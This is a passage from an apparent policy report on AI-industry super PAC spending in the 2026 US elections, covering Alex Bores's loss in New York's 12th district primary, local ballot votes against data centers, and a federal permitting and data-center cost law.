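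Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how much the public had turned against AI. That is plausible, but the networks may also have had other reasons. UA.News reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a better way to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. A group that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to stay out of races that decide which party controls Congress, since the party it opposes might win.

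The exception was South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham was unexpectedly at risk of losing. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her (just over $4.1 million according to Bloomberg). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham got 46.5% of the vote and lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

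Several million dollars of AI money weren't enough to save Graham in a bad year for her party, as the research on advertising would suggest. Her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her, because Republicans lost Senate seats in several states that year and her race was already in doubt when most of the money arrived.

American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Flint and about as much against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost. Some of the Republicans Public First backed lost too.

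### Donors back away

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only when The New York Times reported it on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

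Bloomberg attributes the decision to staff anger after the Bores race. OpenAI employees had criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July some of them gave more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. But the second payment was already late when Bores lost. Leading the Future had expected it by the end of March, almost three months earlier.

Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. OpenAI had already said that "no outside political group" spoke for it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. OpenAI could still benefit from the single set of national rules that Leading the Future wanted, regardless of who paid for the campaign.

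Some candidates had also begun to see the network's support as a liability. About 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse the network's money (Yildirim, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, 2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PAC money during his winning campaign for the state senate (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

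None of this counts as restraint, because the donors changed only where their own money went.

### Winning seats, gaining access and blocking bills

Candidates whom a super PAC network helps elect may not support the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship in 2026. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. This was a setback because a governor can veto the state bills the network most wants to stop. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries in Congress, said after winning that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

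Candidates have little reason to keep quiet about AI after the election. A super PAC can't legally bargain with them over its spending, and they know its ads were mostly about other things.

The Texas Tribune quotes scholars who disagree about what the money buys. Brian Roberts, of the University of Texas, thinks the strategy is to elect "kindred spirits" who already agree with the industry. If he is right, Leading the Future got poor results even where its candidates won, because the Republicans it backed will be in the minority from January 2027 and new members of either party have little influence.

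Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expects a broader effect, saying that politicians will at least listen to an industry that spends heavily and may fear angering it. This access doesn't depend on electing anyone in particular, since even a safe incumbent may take a call from a group that offered help. That would explain why a network might spend money on races its candidates were going to win anyway.

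Access also matters more for blocking a bill than for passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, more than Democrats will have. The network can therefore lose most of its competitive races and still block bills it opposes in Congress. But it also needs 60 votes to pass a national law that overrides state laws.

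The effect of fear is the hardest to measure, because a frightened legislator may never introduce a bill. The bills that did appear are only weak evidence that the fear has limits. Thirteen days after Bores lost, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring annual audits, and the FRONTIER Act followed within another three weeks. But OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the Illinois law, and the FRONTIER Act offered the industry preemption in return, so neither sponsor was risking the kind of attack Bores faced. A better test would be whether legislators still propose the ban on dangerous releases that Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

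Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He wants that to be true, but the midterm results lend his prediction some support. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Public First plans to make AI an issue in races from the presidency down to state legislatures. Legislators who vote on AI bills in 2027 will therefore have to guess whether they risk more from the network's ads or from an opponent who tells voters who paid for those ads.

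## The Bores race in New York's 12th district

The two AI networks fought each other at full strength only once, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on June 23, 2026. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, and groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent about $19 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes.

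### Two backers of the same law

Bores, a former computer engineer, represented the East Side in the state Assembly and was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier companies. He made AI the center of his campaign. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists his proposals, which included independent safety testing of frontier models and a contingency plan with a possible kill switch. In April he also proposed direct payments to make up for lost jobs, funded by taxes on the AI industry.

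Lasher represented the West Side in the Assembly and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, for former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and for Governor Hochul, who later had the act rewritten. He talked about AI less than Bores did, but he supported a national moratorium on building data centers and wanted to limit the government's use of AI for mass surveillance.

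When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy disagreement with Lasher, he couldn't think of one. Brad Carson of Public First thought Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said "We win either way", according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Carson's network was nevertheless spending millions of dollars on one of the two candidates.

It also makes the primary a poor test of whether voters wanted to regulate AI, because those who did could choose either of the leading candidates. However, NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called it one of the purest tests of the election cycle.

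### Attack ads about immigration

Bores entered the race in October 2025. In a campaign article for The Nation, Bores (2026) recounts getting a call on November 16 telling him that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million.

The network opposing Bores attacked his record on AI in an early ad, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In January 2026 the network switched to Trump's deportations, a subject that mattered more to Manhattan Democrats.

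Bores worked at the data company Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, reported that he started as a data scientist and ended as one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government. Palantir had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. The new ad claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE".

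Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) confirms that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract but offers no evidence that he worked on it. Bores also said he left because of Palantir's work for ICE, although the controversy over that work began well before he quit.

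The network did not withdraw the ad. Its position was awkward because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir and supported Trump. Vlasto, speaking for the network, responded that Lonsdale had given to its Republican arm, not to Think Big, which was running the ads.

The ICE ad cost $326,000, nearly three times as much as the network's first ad against Bores in December. Bores still thought the attention helped him, and he had thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation.

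Public First started spending on Bores in February and had outspent Leading the Future by June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, joined in. He told AP that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats", though the threats came from a super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped fund, not from the company.

The help gave Bores's rivals a new reason to criticize him. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Lasher said he could regulate AI better because no big AI company was backing him.

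### Who spent what

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Think Big, part of Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
| A super PAC backed by Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | $10 million |

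The first four amounts come from Transformer, and the last from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. News reports gave different totals for pro-Bores spending because they counted different committees. The three pro-Bores committees together spent about $19 million. WYSU reports that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million for and against Bores. Subtracting the spending against him leaves about $15 million in his favor, which probably includes DREAM NYC's spending but not that of Larsen's committee.

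Bores said after the election that his opponents had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of him. That is close to what Leading the Future had promised to spend, but about $2 million more than the published counts.

Lasher won the final count with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). Many articles still quote the slightly higher election-night shares, which were 39.04% and 35.01% in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

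Outside groups therefore spent about $505 for each vote Bores received, or about $400 if the total was $15 million. Bloomberg's money came to $238 for each vote Lasher received. Leading the Future spent $74 for every ballot cast in the primary.

These averages greatly understate what an extra vote costs, because many of Bores's supporters would have voted for him without seeing an ad. If the $19 million raised his share by 5 percentage points, which would be a large effect, each additional vote cost about $3,500.

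### Two polls in March

In March both networks gave polls to Transformer to show that their ads were working. The networks had spent $2.55 million by then, including $1.95 million against Bores. The third poll below was for another candidate, the lawyer George Conway.

| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First's poll | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future's poll | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
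| Conway's poll | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Final result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

Carson claimed that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary", according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. But a single poll can't show an ad's effect. Public First's result would be the same whether Bores would have polled at 15% or 25% without the attacks. Leading the Future's poll has the same problem, since he may have been at 11% because few people had heard of him.

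A pollster would at least have to ask the same questions before and after the ads to measure their effect. Leading the Future's numbers match those of a poll by Schoen Cooperman Research. The same firm had put Bores at 9% about two weeks earlier, so he rose 2 points, to 11%, while Leading the Future was attacking him. But the firm interviewed only 300 people each time, so the gain could easily be chance.

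The networks' polls also disagreed with each other by more than chance would explain. Public First's poll had Bores 9 points higher and Lasher 13 points higher than the other poll did, although both date from the last week of February. The pollsters must have differed in whom they counted as likely voters or how they asked the question. Differences that large would hide the effect of an ad that moved 2% or 3% of voters. About a third of respondents in each poll were undecided, and each network could choose which polls to release.

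### Why did Bores lose?

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) named OpenAI among the winners on election night, along with Bloomberg and the West Side. The industry had singled out Bores for attack, and he lost. The ads decided the race if they moved as few as 2,152 people, 2% of those who voted, from Bores to Lasher. An effect of that size is possible because campaigns can persuade people in primaries.

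But more than twice as much money was spent trying to persuade the same people to vote for Bores, and the industry gained little from his defeat. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

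Bores's allies think the attack nearly got him elected. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% the day before the election.

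Lasher, whom the AI networks ignored, gained more than Bores over the same period, which is a problem for this theory. Between Leading the Future's poll and the election, Lasher gained 33 points and Bores 24. Measured from Public First's poll, the gains were 20 and 15. These gains came as undecided voters made up their minds and Schlossberg lost support. Lasher's chances on Kalshi also rose, from 61% to 68%.

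The attack clearly brought Bores money and national news coverage. The best evidence is Larsen's $3.3 million, which Larsen said he gave because of the threats. Bores might have done much worse without the money and coverage.

A third possibility is that voters disliked AI money on both sides and punished the candidate most closely associated with it. Lasher's speech suggests he thought the money was unpopular. But Schlossberg made the same argument more bluntly and won only 10.9%. Lasher himself won with $10 million from a billionaire, so this explanation works only if voters objected to AI money in particular, rather than to rich people paying for elections.

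Local support probably best explains Lasher's victory. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Hochul, Bloomberg and many of the district's Democratic clubs also supported him, while Bores had strong union backing. Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* notes that the West Side usually beats the East Side in this part of Manhattan. In 2022, Nadler defeated Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's congresswoman, after redistricting forced them to run against each other. Maloney endorsed Bores in 2026, so support for the two candidates partly followed the same split.

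Lasher trailed in the February polls, but Kalshi's bettors had made him the clear favorite in November, before the networks had spent much. The bettors presumably expected Nadler to support Lasher, who had once worked for him.

Neighborhood loyalty can't explain the whole result, because Lasher also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Older voters may have followed the endorsements of politicians they had known for decades, or they may have seen more of the attack ads because they watch more television, and the results fit both explanations.

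### What would settle it

A survey of people who voted would help most to explain the result. If endorsements decided the race, many of Lasher's voters should know that Nadler supported him and say that it mattered. If AI money backfired, voters who knew who paid for Bores's ads should have been less likely to choose him than similar voters who didn't know. People explain their own votes badly, so comparing these two groups would be more useful than asking people for their reasons.

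An experiment would be better evidence about the ads. Either network could have left a random selection of apartment buildings off its mailing list, then polled residents of the buildings that got mail and those that didn't. This wouldn't work for broadcast television, which reaches the whole district. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw compared neighboring television markets, but that wouldn't work here either, because all of Manhattan is in one market.

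Precinct results could test whether geography mattered. If they closely followed the 2022 contest between Nadler and Maloney, that would suggest old loyalties shaped the vote. Analysts could then check whether the precincts where Bores fell short had older residents or had received more negative mail.

None of these tests could easily show what would have happened if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race. The group's attack attracted both the opposing money and the press coverage, so its indirect effects may have been larger than the direct effects of the ads.

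### The lesson for other legislators

Both networks also wanted to influence politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning legislators not to write AI rules without the industry, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat. In his statement after the vote, Vlasto didn't mention Bores and promised to support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the statement as an admission that the network hadn't caused the defeat. The network may also have seen no advantage in boasting to the winner about AI money.

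The threat to other legislators looks weaker than the one the crypto industry made by attacking Sherrod Brown in 2024. Bores received more than twice as much in support as his attackers spent. Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and Doug Fiefia, who had all worked on state AI bills, won their races in 2026. In the week of the primary, Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic".

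But most state legislators can't count on this kind of help. Bores was running for an open seat in the country's media capital, and he was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then. A network defending dozens of lesser-known legislators could not spend $13 million on each. Opponents can also easily attack a candidate for receiving the network's help, as Bores found in the debates.

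There isn't yet good evidence that sponsors of AI bills have become bolder or more cautious. The 2027 state sessions should provide some, especially if researchers compare legislators who plan to run for higher office with those who don't.

The race could affect who leads on AI bills as well as who votes for them. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and the industry did not target him. An ambitious legislator could reasonably decide that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safe but being the person identified with it is risky. If many legislators think this way, safety bills will have many supporters but nobody willing to spend months negotiating with a reluctant governor.

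## Local votes against data centers

Opponents of data centers could often force a vote themselves, without a legislator to lead them. By September 2026 Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, had counted 38 local ballot measures on data centers. Montminy (2026) reports in *Data Centers on the Ballot* that residents had put 31 of them on the ballot by petition. Voters decided 41 measures on November 3, and opponents of data centers won 40 of them.

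No AI safety bill has a record like that. But these votes were about buildings, and a town that blocks a data center may have no effect on the models a company would have trained there.

### Why voters met AI at a building site

Data centers are easier for people to notice than AI training because they can see a field cleared for one, hear its cooling systems and generators, and read their electricity bill every month. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents in several communities were already making hard choices about money and feared that rising power bills would force more cuts. In northern Florida, Jamil Davis of the group Black Voters Matter asked people about the problems in their lives before asking them to vote. Utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time", he said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data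 centers* (2026).

Residents can also take their complaint to local government. A developer usually needs a town or county to rezone land or issue a permit, and a few votes on a small board can decide the matter. In April 2026 the commissioners of Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, voted 3 to 2 to rezone land for Project Sail, a $17 billion campus of nine buildings. SB 1047's supporters, by contrast, needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. As Wilson's scheme predicts, neighbors are also easier to organize than the possible victims of a dangerous model.

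### Refusals by commissions, councils and a governor

In an early sign of the public mood, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republicans on Georgia's Public Service Commission in November 2025, after repeated increases in electricity bills. The commission regulates the state's main power company. Each won more than 60% of the vote, though mayoral elections in Atlanta and other Democratic cities that day probably helped them. Republicans kept three of the commission's five seats.

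During 2026 a number of towns and counties imposed moratoriums on building data centers, often to give themselves time to write rules. Edmond, Oklahoma, stopped accepting applications, and six days after the midterms its council voted 5 to 0 to extend the pause until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Memphis has also temporarily paused new data centers. Residents there had fought pollution from an existing data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which the pause doesn't close.

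State restrictions are harder for developers to avoid than local ones. A developer can get around a town's ban by moving to the next county, but to avoid a state's pause on grid approvals it has to leave the state or run without the grid. Oregon paused certain permits for new and expanded data centers, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused grid approvals in his state in August 2026. At the time, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa was making data centers central to her campaign for governor, which she won.

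Some local boards that had welcomed data centers began to refuse them. Stafford County, Virginia, approved its first data center in 2023 and issued its first denial at the start of December 2026, according to *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland is a climate activist who opposed the project, but the board's reasons were common in planning disputes. The site was outside the area the county had set aside for heavy industry, and building there threatened wetlands and a historic cemetery. The board's next case was a proposal for 37 data center buildings on more than 1,400 acres.

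### Forty of forty-one

The force of the November measures varied widely. The table regroups the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Of which in Ohio | What voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | 3 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | 8 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium on building | 3 | 0 | Approved |
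| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | 1 | Approved |
| Zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | 3 | Approved |
| Permission for a particular site or deal | 6 | 5 | Rejected |
| Advisory vote | 9 | 1 | Went against data centers every time |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | 0 | Rejected |
| Total | 41 | 21 | |

Seventeen of the 41 measures were bans of some kind. Nine were nonbinding, including all seven in Illinois. The three moratoriums, all in Maine, expire after six months unless the towns extend them or replace them with permanent rules.

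Kansas produced some of the strictest measures. One is a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). No state held a statewide vote, so the headline is wrong, and the bans apply only in the towns and cities that passed them.

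News organizations published different totals because they counted at different times and from different lists. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tracker that followed 45 measures. By early the next morning, 33 restrictions had passed, six more looked likely to pass, one had failed and five places had not reported results. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the tracker's makers added local reporting and county records to Ballotpedia's list, which may be why theirs was longer. An Ohio Capital Journal count had 47 measures, with 44 against data centers, one in favor and two undecided.

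Ballotpedia's count of measures for the whole year up to November 13 is also 47. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 46 of them, including those in all six towns that voted before the midterms.

Ohio's total also depends on whether measures or communities are counted. It had 21 measures in 18 communities, because Wilmington voted on four rezonings. The industry lost all 21 votes. The Cato Institute writes that all 21 were restrictions on data centers that passed, but by Bonatesta's sorting, 15 restrictions passed and voters defeated six proposals that favored data centers.

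The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that it was a simple vote on data centers. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Harwood wanted another one.

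The 40-of-41 result overstates how united the country is against data centers. Residents had to collect signatures for most of the measures, so votes were more likely in places where opposition was strong. Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters across the measures sided against data centers. That share is higher than most national polls find, which is consistent with the votes having taken place mainly where opposition was strongest.

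Even so, a petition doesn't guarantee a win. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force votes on the financing of a data center already under construction. On December 1 voters approved the financing, up to $55 billion in bonds (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That brought the year's record to 46 wins in 49 votes. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban a week later.

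The industry's spending didn't help it much. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the money was spent on these measures. If the figure is roughly right, it fits research suggesting that political ads do little for a position most people already dislike.

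### Noise, water and distrust of AI

In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers and let them explain their answers in their own words. The results, published in The Conversation, showed that 65% opposed building data centers in their community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. A Heatmap survey published the same month found 75% opposition, according to The New Republic.

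The most common reason was harm to the environment, which 28% of respondents mentioned. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise or the look of the site, and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Only 10% mentioned utility costs, even though politicians and organizers talk about bills so much.

A minority therefore cited distrust of AI, about as many as complained about noise and views. The question was open-ended, so 13% probably understates the share whose dislike of AI affects their view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Party could explain part of that link, since Democrats are more likely both to worry about AI and to oppose data centers.

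Some of the most active opponents do not oppose the technology itself. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures against Project Sail, works in technology and thinks data centers are necessary. She objected to the county turning rural conservation land into an industrial zone, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. Joel Specht of Conneaut, Ohio, wanted to protect viable farmland.

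A survey experiment could separate opposition to AI from concern about electricity bills. Researchers would describe the same building to everyone, but tell some people that it will train advanced AI and others that it will store hospital records. They could also vary whether the developer guarantees that local electricity bills won't rise. If the guarantee removes most of the opposition and the building's purpose hardly matters, AI companies can overcome most local resistance by paying to keep bills down, without changing their models.

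The industry seems to be counting on that. Shortly after the election, the group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including openness about projects, paying for power and using little water. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) names four of the group's members, all of which build or run data centers for others. The pledge is level 1 on this scale and does not address how anyone trains or tests a model.

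### What the bans stop

Many of the partial bans apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. This limit allows ordinary data centers but blocks "hyperscale" campuses, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies want. According to the National Law Review, critics complain that the limit is hard to measure and relies on old data about average data center size. It still targets frontier AI reasonably well, because the largest AI campuses draw hundreds of megawatts.

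The bans mostly affect future projects because state law often protects developers that already have their approvals, under a doctrine called vested rights. Ohio had more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those with permits to go ahead largely as planned.

The city commission of Piqua, Ohio, approved a data center for Meta in November 2025. A year later voters banned data centers by 2 to 1 and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and the vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. If the approval is legally protected, Meta will keep its site despite the ban and the recalls. But officials in other towns will have noticed the recalls, which may prevent more data centers than the ban does.

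It is hard to say how much construction the opposition has stopped. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy had proposed a project worth nearly $1 billion, including a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell power to a data center next door. After 77% of voters backed a ban, the company said it would take time to evaluate the result. Campaigners could list this as a cancelled project, but Smartland was planning to build only the power plant, and the data center was still a possible customer. A developer may also pursue several sites when it needs only one.

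Project Sail is the largest project at clear risk. Opponents needed 10,971 valid signatures to force a referendum and had 11,065. On January 12, 2027, Coweta County will vote on whether to repeal the rezoning and ban all data centers in the county (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*, 2026). The county expects legal challenges, so even a clear result may not settle the matter.

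A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid. Ohio campaigners tried to put a constitutional amendment with the 25-megawatt limit on the 2026 ballot but missed the deadline to collect 413,487 signatures. They are now aiming for November 2027. Their chances look good if they can gather the signatures, since 71% of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll supported a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But people who support a pause may not support a permanent ban, and a statewide campaign would let the industry concentrate its advertising on a single vote.

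### Does this restrain frontier companies?

The Cato Institute thinks communities should decide whether to accept or reject data centers, and it opposes the national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. On this view, a town that rejects a data center is making a decision about land use, as it would be if it rejected a warehouse, rather than voting on AI.

The residents' explanations mostly support Cato's view. The measures also affect far more than frontier AI, because data centers mostly do ordinary cloud computing. The companies residents opposed were often developers that few voters had heard of, such as EdgeConneX, Serverfarm and Applied Digital, rather than OpenAI or Google.

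The argument that local votes could still restrain frontier companies depends on the supply of electricity. Training a model takes a great deal of it, AI is the main reason for new data center construction, and sites that can get enough power quickly are scarce. The typical power project completed in 2025 had waited more than five years between requesting a grid connection and starting to operate, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026). An investor at Andreessen Horowitz, which unlike the laboratory has a stake in faster approvals, put the wait for fully connecting a large data center at 5 to 10 years. A company that loses a site near the front of the connection queue may therefore be delayed by years, even if it can build in the next county.

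How much local refusals would slow training depends on how much power the company loses. Suppose it planned to train a model in 100 days using 1,000 megawatts, and refusals leave it with 900. If computing falls in proportion to power, training would take 111 days. With 500 megawatts, it would take 200. The company could avoid a small delay by reassigning computers from less important work.

Frontier companies are also likely to be the last to run short of data center capacity. The National Law Review expects local limits to make existing data centers more valuable, because they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents. Cato worries that small and medium-sized firms will struggle to find enough capacity. Frontier companies can outbid them, and those that already own large data centers may even gain, because their rivals will find it harder to catch up.

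Companies can also build elsewhere. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said he hoped Ohio would not "deter us and send us to other states". Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and to Musk's renewed talk of data centers in space. It offers no evidence that American opposition caused either, and a company might well build in Malaysia to serve customers in Asia. After the midterms, however, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

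A local ban is a level 4 power over a single site. It can change where a company builds and perhaps how soon a model is ready, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could count that delay as a success. But a ban applies equally to careful and reckless companies, and it doesn't require either to test a model or report an accident. The votes are too recent to have affected any model, because most of the sites they block would have taken years to build.

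### Congress makes data centers pay, and makes building easier

The broader energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), became law within a month after the midterms. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to take it up and passed it ten days later. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans against, as Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026) reports. Trump signed it two days later.

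BAAJA goes well beyond the failed Ratepayer Protection Act, which would only have told state regulators to consider a standard. It instructs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees power lines between states, to rewrite its pricing rules so that large data centers pay the infrastructure costs they cause, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026) explains that new data centers must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Freedom Bunker adds that these data centers stay liable for the costs even if they end a contract early.

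Companies had already promised something similar in a voluntary pledge that Trump promoted. BAAJA made that promise a legal duty, which matters because some operators had since resisted paying for grid upgrades.

Voter anger clearly helped the bill. The Associated Press linked the bill to the wave of Democrats who had just won office promising to clamp down on data centers. The bill addresses complaints about electricity costs, but not the most common reason for opposing data centers in the August survey. It does nothing about data centers' air pollution or water use, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects*. Oregon's two Democratic senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public land, but Republicans blocked it.

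The rest of the law makes it easier to build by setting a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews, speeding up approval of transmission lines and limiting lawsuits. The White House said this would allow more data centers. A frontier company short of power would probably accept a higher electricity bill to get connected sooner, so a law prompted by voters' anger may help the largest AI companies more than it hurts them.

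Democrats could have held out for better terms. Most House Democrats voted no, and some opponents argued that the party should have waited a few weeks for its new majorities, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Supporters in the New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderates, called the data center rules the toughest yet. Senators got the final 494-page text on a Saturday and voted to take it up two days later, and nobody held a public hearing, according to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*. Although voters had made data centers a prominent issue, the details of the bill passed with little public attention, much as Culpepper would expect.

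The law deals mainly with federal approvals, not local zoning, so a town can still refuse to rezone a farm. But its residents will find it harder to fight the gas plant or power line that serves a data center in the next town. If the project needed a federal environmental review, they now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and can sue only if they commented during the review. Even if they win, the court can't stop construction while the agency corrects its review.

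## The November 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, in the most lopsided midterm in half a century. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) puts their House vote margin at 14 points, 56% to 42%. The winning party's margin was below 10 points in 2006, 2010 and 2018. By November 22, Democrats had won at least 258 House seats, a gain of 44, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. They also flipped six governorships, which gave them a majority of governors for the first time since 2011, as Lau and colleagues note.

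Many of the winners had attacked data centers or promised to regulate AI. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, so victories by AI's critics are weak evidence that the issue won votes.

### What the candidates talked about

In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign against Jon Husted, according to CBS News. Much of the argument was about tax breaks. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* quotes Pete Maysmith of the League of Conservation Voters, who said Husted had voted for "massive tax giveaways" to data center developers and that this helped Brown win. Maysmith's group campaigns on the environment, so it has a reason to credit the issue for Brown's win.

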